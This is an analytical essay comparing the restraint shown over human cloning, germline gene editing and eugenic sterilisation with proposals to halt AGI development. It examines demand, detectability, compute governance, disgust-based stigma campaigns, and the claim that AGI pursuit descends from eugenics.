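Congress had enacted none of the several bills against reproductive cloning by 2005, according to a review that year by Pew Charitable Trusts. *Deja you* (2013), a blog post on the law, reached the same conclusion, and a 2020 update to it says that reproductive cloning still appeared to be legal. Writers nevertheless sometimes state that the United States bans human cloning. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice*, a 2025 paper, lists the United States among countries where cloning is "explicitly banned" and cites the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate and never became law.

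Only some U.S. states have laws against human cloning. The New Atlantis' 2015 *Appendix* lists seven states that clearly prohibited both kinds of cloning and ten, including California, that prohibited only reproductive cloning. The other 33 had no clear prohibition. The *Appendix* found federal restrictions only on government funding.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, claims authority over human cloning. In a 1998 letter, it said that anyone who wanted to clone a human being must apply for its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". According to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, the FDA sent the letter only to the ethics boards of research institutes and medical centres and never followed it up. The New Atlantis supports a federal ban, so it has a reason to stress the regulatory gap, but the other sources agree that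 it exists.

Tegmark's statement that people banned cloning is true of many countries but of only about a third of American states. In the other states, a regulator claimed authority over any private fertility doctor who attempted cloning, but no law was written to stop it. The United States has many such doctors and many wealthy customers, so if legal bans were the main obstacle, someone there would probably have tried it openly.

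### What scientists went on cloning

Scientists gave up cloning only as a way to produce children. Several groups made cloned human embryos for research in 2013 and 2014. The New Atlantis reports that roughly one in five embryos in the 2013 experiments reached the blastocyst stage, when researchers can take stem cells, compared with about half of ordinary IVF embryos. Cloning is also the main method breeders and laboratories use to produce genetically engineered pigs and cattle, and companies sell pet owners clones of their dogs and cats.

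Monkeys provide the best evidence on whether a human could be cloned because, like humans, they are primates. In 2010 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov reported that it had transferred 67 cloned rhesus embryos to ten females. Five became pregnant, but only one fetus developed a heartbeat, and its mother miscarried after 81 days. Researchers in Shanghai succeeded in 2018, cloning two long-tailed macaques from the cells of a fetus. Two more cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. In 2024 Chinese scientists described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years.

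The refusal to clone children has therefore not put the ability out of reach. People have kept improving the method for other purposes, and someone who wanted to clone a child today would start from a much better position than in 1997. If a ban covered only superintelligence, other AI research would likewise make superintelligence easier to build every year.

There was never much reason to clone a human. Suppose both partners in a couple carry the gene for Tay-Sachs, a fatal childhood disease. Each child they conceive has a one-in-four chance of having it. A clone of either parent would be a healthy carrier, but the couple can also avoid the disease by using donor sperm or eggs, or by testing IVF embryos before implanting one. Someone hoping for a second Einstein would get a child with Einstein's genes but a completely different upbringing. A few people wanted clones anyway. In 2002 Clonaid,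 a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, claimed to have produced one but never supplied proof.

Cloning a child was also dangerous, and the public consistently opposed it. Since danger, disapproval and lack of demand all discouraged cloning, its history alone cannot show which mattered most. Germline editing is a better test because the technique has become more precise and some people now want to sell it.

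### Germline editing after He Jiankui

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that one colleague was sentenced to two years and another to 18 months. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) adds that He Jiankui was barred for life from reproductive medicine.

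Scientists condemned him, but many objected to the timing and the risk more than to the aim. Objections based on safety weaken as the technique gets safer. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of the 2018 international summit where he presented his work. They judged the risks too great for clinical trials "at this time", but said in the same statement that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Other leading scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing tool, called for a moratorium.

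On paper, the prohibition on heritable genome editing is broad. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Fewer countries prohibited editing embryos for laboratory research. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 23 prohibited it, 11 explicitly permitted it and 56 had no policy.

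The American prohibition on implanting edited embryos is fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a clause of about a hundred words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade. The clause stops the FDA from considering any proposal for a clinical trial with edited embryos, and nobody may lawfully implant one without the FDA's consent. If Congress left the clause out of a single year's bill, companies could start to apply. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and technology at Arizona State University, says the clause has "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should be permanent.

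Several companies hope to cross that line. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million to study whether editing can safely correct inherited diseases. Gerut's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025) reports that Preventive's investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Independent also names Altman as a backer. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* is more exact, reporting that Mulherin made the investment and says Altman is supportive. Preventive has reportedly considered running experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

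Another company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics the same month and promised to work only in the United States. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal restrictions. The centre, which campaigns against heritable editing, calls this an "end-run". *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September Origin was testing its method on cells in New York City. Tie sounds much like the AI executives who think superintelligence is inevitable. A profile by Kleeman (2026) uses a quotation as its headline, *‘There is no way to stop this’*.

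University researchers have also moved forward with embryo editing. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University edited two places in the DNA of single-cell human embryos with base editing, which changes individual letters without cutting through both strands. They did not start any pregnancies. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos, supported the research. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, quotes the genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor, who thinks the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement". Stein (2025) reported that He Jiankui had gone "from repentant to defiant" since leaving prison and intended to resume his work.

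The medical need for embryo editing is small. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that, across 19 single-gene disorders, such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide stating that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement" and told the audience that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. He thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three scientific societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that same year that the research needed to understand the risks would alone take much more than a decade.

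Fear of AI motivates some of the supporters. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded the group that organised the meeting, told Undark that AI was "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and that he hoped a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing that. He wants to stop AI development, which others call inevitable, and speed up the technology that could produce such a generation, even though most countries forbid it.

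Other companies sell information about parents' existing embryos without editing their DNA. Orchid offers to scan embryos for more than 1,000 genetic diseases. Herasight also predicts height and IQ in some cases. Its own studies report that choosing among five embryos lowers the risk of various diseases by 20 to 44 percent, but nobody outside the company has replicated them. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told Gerut that even the optimists expect a gain of only three or four IQ points. Parents can buy these services today, so the refusal to edit the germline has not stopped people from selecting children for their traits.

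Editing babies' genes remains forbidden, and no company has announced a pregnancy from an edited embryo. But investors funded the work once newer tools seemed more precise and a market for enhancement seemed possible, even though the laws had hardly changed. This suggests that danger and lack of demand explain much of the earlier restraint that people credit to moral agreement. If so, a refusal to develop AI would be less likely to hold, because AI already has investors and customers.

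### How eugenic sterilisation ended

State eugenics had plenty of support and took a long time to stop. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927. In 1942 the Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising repeat offenders, partly because the law exempted embezzlers but not thieves, though it left *Buck v. Bell* in place.

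The exposure of Nazi crimes did not end the programmes either. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilisations after 1945. Sweden kept its 1934 sterilisation law until the mid-1970s. Japan adopted its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, and doctors there sterilised about 16,500 people without their consent before the government dropped the eugenic provisions in 1996. In 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the law had been unconstitutional and that the state owed its victims compensation.

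In the United States, both the science and the standing of the victims changed. Geneticists no longer believed that poverty or "feeble-mindedness" passed from parent to child in any simple way. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, whose mother could not read and had signed the consent form with an X. The family sued, and a federal judge found that government programmes had paid to sterilise poor people on a large scale, some of them under threat of losing welfare benefits. New federal rules on consent followed. Virginia repealed its law in 1974 and California in 1979.

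State sterilisation ended about seventy years after the first law. For most of that time, the people who suffered from the policy were in institutions or too poor to sue, and the officials who ran it were not harmed by it. If AI harms people in a similar way, for instance when an agency uses a bad system to decide who gets benefits, this history gives some hope that courts and legislatures will eventually stop it, and good reason to expect a delay. A government can repeal a sterilisation law even though it cannot undo the operations, but campaigners against superintelligence fear a harm that would leave nobody alive to change the law.

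### Cloning and AI compared

Human cloning, unlike eugenics, is a precedent for rejecting a practice before it begins, but AI lacks most of the features that make cloning easy to forgo.

| Feature | Cloning a child | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Very small | Very large, and already being met by current models |
| Profit | No proven market | Large sales and investment |
| Military value | Doubtful, and a clone takes decades to grow up | High, with rival states afraid of falling behind |
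| Early signs of failure | Deaths and defects in animals before anyone tried it on people | Visible faults in current models, but the worst failures may come only with stronger ones |
| Ease of detection | Low, since one clinic could do it privately | High while a model is in training, low once people have copies |
| Substitutes | Donor eggs and sperm, embryo testing, adoption | Weaker or more specialised AI, for many purposes |
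| Stage when restraint began | Before any confirmed human attempt | After companies had sold earlier models widely |

The differences in demand and profit are the hardest for the advocates to explain away. Their best answer is Grace's point that an AI its makers cannot control would have no value to them. If she is right, then as with a cloned child, nobody has a good reason to pay for uncontrollable superintelligence, however much they would pay for safe superintelligence. But a company that wrongly believes it can control its system will still expect it to be enormously valuable, so her answer works only if developers come to accept that they cannot control it.

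Experts accepted the danger of cloning early because they could see it. Ian Wilmut, who had led the work on Dolly, reported with colleagues in 2001 that cloned fetuses often grew badly, had heart and lung defects or died before birth. No comparable experiment can show in advance what a superintelligence would do. Grace suggests that opponents create "compelling demos of risk", using the faults of existing systems to warn people about later ones. Such demonstrations are weaker evidence than the defects and deaths seen in cloned animals, since a developer can always reply that the next model will behave better. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) expects particular trouble with models that can automate AI research, because the incentive to build them would be strong and their danger would be harder to see than that of a model that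 could cause harm directly.

Military rivalry hardly arose with cloning. An army of clones would need about eighteen years to grow up, and a government can recruit able soldiers sooner. Barnett thinks that a country that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint would require each side to check on the other. Some AI chips may be in secret military data centres that no government wants to open to inspectors. The advocates can point to China, which imprisoned He Jiankui when it could have treated his editing of babies' genes as a head start in improving its population. That supports Aguirre's hope that a great power may restrain itself for its own reasons. However, edited babies would have brought China no advantage for a generation, while an AI system could be useful to an army as soon as it works.

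Training a frontier AI model is easier to detect than editing embryos. He Jiankui could edit embryos in secret because the work needs only a small laboratory and a fertility clinic. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, so the few suppliers can act as a checkpoint. Gene editing has a similar checkpoint in the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR technologies and forbids licensees to use them for human germline modification.

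This advantage may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable one would take about 400 chips in five years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fast rate. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 30 chips would fit in an ordinary office. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, though this restriction would be much harder to enforce. Grace complains that people often dismiss a rule as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, which is a fair complaint when the aim is only to gain time.

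Would-be parents had substitutes that gave them nearly everything they wanted from cloning. The advocates promise something similar with AI. Aguirre would allow powerful tools below his cap on computing power, and Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing systems. That would satisfy a company that wants help with its software or accounts, but not a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals or an investor counting on machines that can do every job.

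Cloning and AI also differ in timing. Boy Vijlbrief, a medical ethicist at Erasmus University Medical Center, described the Collingridge dilemma to Undark. While a technology is new, governments can easily control it but don't know enough to do so wisely, and by the time they understand it, people may depend on it too much to change course. Cloning largely avoided this dilemma because animal experiments revealed the risks before anyone depended on cloned children. People increasingly depend on AI while its greatest risks are still disputed. The advocates reply that superintelligence itself does not exist yet, and Barnett argues that governments can keep the option of a halt at a fairly small cost if they start tracking chips now.

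Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to go back once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A few chips are enough to run a model that took thousands to train. Even if its owner deleted every copy, rival governments could not confirm it, and each would have a reason to build its own.

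## Moral disgust and stigma as a way to restrain AI

When people first heard about Dolly the sheep, many found the idea of a cloned child repulsive before they had heard any argument against it. Some opponents of AGI want the public to react to AGI the same way. They reason that if scientists avoided human cloning partly because it would have disgraced them, the threat of disgrace might also keep engineers away from AGI. This plan raises an old philosophical question, whether disgust is any guide to what is wrong, and a practical one, whether anyone can direct public disgust at the right target.

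### Kass on repugnance

Leon Kass, a University of Chicago professor who trained as a physician and a biochemist, began arguing against human cloning in 1967, when he answered Joshua Lederberg in the *Washington Post*. His best-known case appeared in *The New Republic* in June 1997, a few months after the news about Dolly. In the longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), Kass concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he claims that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.

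His examples include incest between father and daughter, eating human flesh, mutilating a corpse and murder. He doubts that anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of these acts, yet nobody thinks the horror is suspect for that reason. Someone who explained the wrong of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

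1. People feel horror at some acts, and the horror is justified even though nobody can fully explain it.
2. Most people feel the same kind of horror at human cloning.
3. So their horror is evidence that cloning is wrong, and anyone who wants to allow it must show that the horror is mere timidity or superstition.

Kass's conclusion is about who bears the burden of proof, so it is weaker than a claim that disgust is always right. He also argues, without appealing to disgust, that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of the person copied, that parents would be manufacturing children to a design, and that the first attempts would be experiments on someone who could not consent. Most of these arguments rest on his view of the family, in which a child ought to come from a man and a woman and be a surprise to both, but the objection to experimenting on a child does not.

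McConnell and Kennett (2016) point out in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* that Kass aimed his argument at in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as well as cloning. IVF is now routine, which suggests either that the early repugnance was mistaken or, as Kass would say, that people can get used to anything. Either possibility is a problem for a campaign based on disgust at AI, because the disgust could be mistaken or could fade with use, and a great many people already use AI.

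*The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, offers a more guarded defence of taboos, describing the feelings behind them as necessary and always powerful, but not always reliable. This makes them a poor guide to the truth, though their power might be enough for a campaigner.

### Nussbaum's reply

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) argues that most of Kass's examples can be condemned without appealing to disgust. Murder, rape and incest with a child all harm someone who has not consented, so John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may restrain people to prevent harm to others already covers them. The main exception is mutilating a corpse, and she thinks people should reason about that case instead of relying on disgust.

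She then puts a dilemma to Kass. Many people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people who appear in public. If he calls this disgust wise, his view is monstrous. If he calls it mistaken, he needs a test for telling good disgust from bad, and he doesn't offer one.

A defender of Kass could distinguish disgust at an act, such as cloning, from disgust at a kind of person. This answers the example of disgust at Jews, but it answers the example of mixed-race couples less easily, because people were partly disgusted by something the couples did. Kass could also say that disgust is evidence that puts the burden of proof on a practice's defenders, and that better arguments later outweighed the disgust at mixed marriages, but this would have required the couples to win the argument before they could marry.

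Nussbaum thinks emotion has a place in moral argument, and she defends indignation. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, she says that a parent whose child has been murdered can give others reasons to share the anger, while someone who finds gay men disgusting has no reasons to offer.

Nussbaum also draws on the psychologist Paul Rozin, who distinguishes disgust from the sense of danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is gone, but they refuse to eat a sterilised cockroach. Disgust can therefore remain after the danger has gone, and it can also be absent where the danger is great. Nussbaum observes that racism and sexism have done enormous damage in societies where they were too popular to disgust anyone. Similarly, people might not be disgusted by a pleasant and useful AI system, however dangerous it was.

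### Miller's forecast of a backlash

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks moral condemnation could slow AI more than formal regulation. He wrote *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) for a contest in which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy asked how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 2043. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss risks from AI. He complained that most forecasters considered how hard AGI would be to build but overlooked the possibility that the public would turn against the people building it.

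He expected the backlash to begin with visible harms, such as lost jobs, AI pornography and killings by hijacked drones. The public has already learned to fear artificial minds from two centuries of stories since *Frankenstein*, so these harms would only have to link that fear to a real industry. The stigma would then spread from the researchers to everyone who deals with them.

Stigma would hurt AI researchers' careers first. These researchers are used to admiration, and Miller thinks they would cope badly if friends avoided them, partners left them and landlords refused to rent to them. They could also earn good salaries in cybersecurity or video games, so many of them would leave AI.

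Investors would also avoid AI, as many already avoid tobacco and weapons, and funds that screen companies on ethical criteria could add it to their exclusions. Because moral disgust works by contagion, a disgraced laboratory would taint the large corporation that owned it. Shareholders would sell their shares, and the corporation would have to close the laboratory or get rid of it. Cloud providers, chip makers, banks and law firms would cut their ties for the same reason.

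Law comes last in Miller's account because he thinks legislation usually needs stigma to come first. Public horror at mustard gas in the First World War led to bans on chemical weapons, and American states legalised cannabis as the stigma against it faded. He says it was "fairly easy" to ban human cloning once people had stigmatised it in the 1990s. He argues that if people in both the United States and China came to see AGI as evil, their governments could agree to stop it, and citizens would report secret projects much as they would report human traffickers.

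Cloning is weaker evidence for this last step than he suggests. Almost everyone disapproved of cloning children, yet the United Nations could not agree on a treaty and the US Congress never passed a ban. The step about investors is also doubtful, because a corporation can get rid of a small laboratory to save its reputation, but not a technology that it has built into most of its products.

Grace describes a way for stigma to spread beyond the people who believe in it. Her example is political correctness, which some people enforce because they fear being punished for not punishing others. A fairly small number of convinced people can keep such a norm going. She thinks that, similarly, if enough people came to see AI research as bad, others who did not share the concern might also stay out of the field.

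One reader of Miller's essay objected that if sexual disgust could stop a technology, the internet and video games would be illegal by now. The same reader thought cloning was the closest precedent for AI but still not a good one, because the gains from cloning were uncertain and its methods specialised, whereas every part of the economy uses computing power. Miller replied that the huge gains expected from AGI are also speculative, and that people stop believing in a technology's benefits once they have stigmatised it. He cited behaviour genetics and intelligence research, which he says were very promising until political attacks stunted them. Another reader answered that these are niche subjects with little money behind them. The stigma has had limits even in these fields, since Herasight now sells parents predictions of their embryos' IQ.

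At first Miller said he was predicting a backlash, not recommending one, but he later recommended it in a post about the AGI industry, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...* He wants campaigners to ostracise the leaders, funders and staff of AGI companies, including safety staff, and to call them evil. He thinks they could earn forgiveness by leaving, exposing what they had seen and joining the campaign.

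### Where the cloning taboo came from

People on AI forums disagree about what produced the taboo on cloning, which matters to anyone who hopes to copy it. One contributor asked whether opponents of AGI could reproduce the taboos that surround some biotechnologies. Another replied sarcastically that it would take a dictator who rose to power promising a utopia built on deep learning and then killed eleven million civilians, implying that the taboo is a legacy of Nazi eugenics. The first contributor doubted this because a quick search for articles on the ethics of cloning had turned up hardly any mention of the Nazis. They added that people object to making viruses more dangerous simply because it is dangerous. They also wondered, without recommending it, whether Christians might become upset about the creation of minds.

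Two participants in a separate exchange about human genetic engineering were similarly split. One thought that disgust at eugenics held people back. The other thought that small gains that would take decades to arrive simply weren't worth the risk of disabling a child for life. The second also doubted that countries with different moral outlooks would all refuse something out of disgust. The first replied that people in nearly every society find murder and rape disgusting.

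The Nazi explanation is hard to accept on its own, because Lederberg and Sinsheimer praised cloning in 1966 and 1972, when millions of people still remembered the war. That memory probably mattered more by 1997, since "eugenics" had become a term of abuse by then. It could also have shaped attitudes without appearing in articles on ethics, as the contributor who ran the search admitted.

Religion cannot explain the whole taboo either. Kass reports that both believers and atheists recoiled from cloning. At the United Nations, even governments that disagreed about research cloning agreed in opposing cloning to produce children. Religious views about embryos help explain the disagreement over research more than the shared opposition to cloning children.

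Safety clearly influenced official policy. In June 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton, called attempts to clone a child morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended a legal ban for the next three to five years. A time limit fits the objection that cloning is unsafe much better than the objection that it is wrong in itself. The public's revulsion seems to have had other causes. Kass writes that people were repelled by the prospect of crowds of look-alikes, a woman raising her own twin, a child conceived to replace a dead one, and scientists playing God, none of which has much to do with miscarriages or birth defects.

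The taboo therefore seems to have had several causes, not all of which would apply to AI. If the taboo depends on the memory of an atrocity, opponents of AI have no equivalent. They would have to wait for a disaster, which would be too late if the disaster were extinction, or persuade people that AGI is itself a kind of eugenics.

A religious taboo might extend to machines that people regard as minds. In a discussion of *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, a post about a small Twitter poll, one participant suggested that religious conservatives might feel disgust at "simulated souls". But a company could answer that its system has no soul or feelings, and a system without either could be just as dangerous.

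The feelings Kass describes are mostly about birth and kinship. They might transfer to artificial lovers or copies of dead relatives, but would hardly transfer to a system that designs software or weapons.

A taboo based on safety would best fit the campaigners' purpose, because most of them are worried about danger. It would also be the hardest to create through disgust. People would need evidence of the danger, and there is no evidence about superintelligence as plain as the dead and deformed animals that turned scientists against cloning a child.

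### Useful work and the wrong people

A stigma can spread to work that its supporters did not originally oppose. Kass worried about cloned embryos in laboratories even if researchers did not plan to produce a child, because he thought the embryos would make it easier for someone else to do so. Embryonic stem cell research met similar resistance. President George W. Bush, who chose Kass to lead his council on bioethics, restricted federal funding to stem cell lines that already existed. *Kass in the Firing Line* (2003), a sympathetic profile from the Center for Bioethics and Culture, says that Kass seemed to support this approach in a 2002 book and calls him an enthusiastic believer in scientific progress.

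Restrictions on embryonic stem cell research were a side effect for people who objected only to cloned babies, but people who believe that an embryo has the rights of a person wanted that research restricted. One reader of an essay that called human-like AI an abomination complained that opponents of stem cell research had made the same appeal to the special status of humans. Another reader saw nothing wrong with putting one's own species first.

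The mismatch could be worse with AI, because most of the events Miller expects to start the backlash involve narrow AI (systems built for a limited task), while the danger he fears comes from AGI. A reader who agreed that a backlash was coming predicted it would miss AGI for this reason. Another thought the public would blame whoever made the pornography or the killer drones and leave the rest of the industry alone. If either is right, the companies building AGI could escape the worst of the stigma.

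Stigma may also drive the more careful researchers out of AI. Miller observes that researchers in disgraced fields tend to be disagreeable and stubborn, because the others have left. If the same happened in AI, the people who cared most about moral criticism would leave first, and AGI might arrive later but would be built by the most reckless researchers.

In the discussion of Miller's plea, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, whose job is to make AI systems behave as intended, told Miller that shaming would not work. The researcher said they took the risks seriously and had chosen the job for that reason. A comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann only made the researcher less willing to talk to the critics. This is one person's reaction, and few people would admit that shaming might work on them.

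Some of Miller's allies want to condemn AI work without condemning the people who do it. One retold a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for some hooligans to die, and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. This ally would happily tell an engineer "the work you're doing is evil", but thinks calling the engineer evil makes it harder for them to change sides gradually. Miller answered that ten years of friendly contact had failed, and that AI companies pay people enough to ignore their qualms.

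Nussbaum's distinction between indignation and disgust helps clarify this dispute. When Miller accuses the companies of risking the lives of other people's children, he expresses indignation at a harm, and anyone can examine his reasons. When he imagines landlords and relatives shunning researchers as tainted, he relies on something much closer to disgust. Campaigners could make the accusation without the shunning, but Miller doubts that this would work, because he thinks ordinary people believe in a threat only if those who warn of it treat the people responsible as enemies.

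### Arguments that would stop most technology

One reviewer counted Grace's essay among the most important posts of 2022 but was uneasy about what followed it. Campaigners had begun to win support for slowing AI by talking about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. The reviewer thought that accepting such arguments would mean opposing a large share of technological progress, the main cause of humanity's success. The reviewer was tempted to ally with people who had these worries, and thought doing so might even be right, but found it hard to be in an alliance without absorbing the allies' beliefs.

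*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects to the goal of restraining AI as well as the arguments for it. The post argues that if AI can replace human labour, it will eventually produce nearly all economic growth, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but most later inventions depended on it.

Advocates of a pause deny that they oppose progress. Grace titled one section of her essay "Technological choice is not luddism". *Pausing AI is progress* compares AI with aircraft, in which people value safety over novelty. *We can prevent progress* distinguishes two meanings of "progress", having more technology and having a better life. A machine that destroyed humanity would be a technological advance, but it would end progress in the second sense. Miller adds that narrow AI has much clearer benefits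 than AGI, so people could keep narrow AI and refuse AGI.

These replies are persuasive if the useful kinds of AI can be separated from the dangerous kind. The comparison with electricity assumes they can't, because the growth is supposed to come from systems that can do almost any job. If so, refusing AGI means giving up most of the growth, and the advocates have to argue that the risk of catastrophe is large enough to justify the loss. Disgust cannot settle that question because it does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

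The replies also do not address the reviewer's worry about method. Someone can agree that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and still doubt that a public roused by job losses and pornography would oppose only superintelligence. Miller wants to delay AGI until researchers know better whether they can align it. If they succeeded in aligning it, campaigners who had relied on disgust would have to persuade the public to accept something it had learned to find disgusting. Rozin's experiment with a sterilised cockroach suggests that proof of safety might not be enough.

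## The claim that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics

People already condemn eugenics, so if the pursuit of AGI grew out of it, critics would have less need to create a new taboo. The best-known case for such a link is "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper that Timnit Gebru and Torres published in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her over her concerns about language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres used to belong to one of the movements the paper criticises. The paper's thesis, according to DAIR's web page about it, is that the values behind much of the push for AGI have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics.

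### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its followers tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, dates the second wave to the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Second-wave eugenicists deny any connection with the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt them.

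"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven ideologies that the paper treats as an example of second-wave eugenics:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to exceed present human limits.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which formed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: AI will soon improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- Cosmism: people should spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe. Gebru and Torres mean the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, not the Russian movement of the nineteenth century.
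- Rationalism: a community that grew up around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and explains how longtermism leads to AGI. Torres cites an estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 future people. Someone who accepts that number and wants to help as many people as possible will care far more about the distant future than about anyone alive today. For that person, AGI becomes the most important thing to work on, because an AGI that did what its makers wanted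 could bring those future people into existence, while one that killed everybody would prevent it.

The historical argument can be set out like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share its members and hopes.
3. People who hold these ideologies founded, funded or inspired the organisations that are trying to build AGI.
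4. The prejudices of the early eugenicists are still common among them.
5. So eugenic ideals drive the pursuit of AGI, and the people it harms are often the kind of people whom eugenics harmed.

Gebru and Torres also make the practical argument that engineers cannot design proper safety tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody has said what it is for. They call such systems "unscoped" and urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. They add that the race for AGI consumes enormous resources, and that describing AI as a humanlike being or a threat to everyone's survival helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they do now.

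"Descends from" can mean that the same people were involved, that later people adopted the same ideas, or that the same wrongs continue. Membership lists, letters, and shared teachers or donors would be evidence that the same people were involved. Shared ideas are harder to prove because some eugenic ideas are much older than eugenics. Plato, for example, wanted the state to breed better rulers. A critic therefore has to find an idea that is distinctive of eugenics and show how later writers got it. Showing that the same wrongs continue requires no historical link, only evidence that the people building AGI mistreat others as eugenicists did, and do so more than the rest of the technology industry.

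### From Julian Huxley to the AI companies

Julian Huxley is the most important person in this claimed lineage. He was an evolutionary biologist, the brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley and the first head of UNESCO. In a 1957 essay, he proposed "transhumanism" as the name for the belief that humanity could transcend itself. According to Globaia's illustrated guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* is a book-length study of him, so AI's critics did not invent his place in the movement's history.

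An essay from the University of Fribourg calls transhumanism "just eugenics in a new guise" and points to a 1962 London meeting, "Man and His Future", where Huxley was a leading figure. Haldane, Muller and Lederberg also spoke there. By then Haldane had imagined growing embryos outside the womb, and Muller had recommended artificial insemination for eugenic purposes. Lederberg argued for cloning people in 1966. So the same small group discussed most of the technologies that appear in these comparisons.

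But Huxley's transhumanism meant "man remaining man, but transcending himself", while many later transhumanists hope to become something other than human. His essay also appeared some thirty years before the organised movement of the late 1980s. Transhumanists have claimed him as a forerunner, as Bostrom did in a 2005 history of the movement. Claiming him afterwards is weaker evidence of descent than having been his student, though it does show that they recognised his ideas as like their own.

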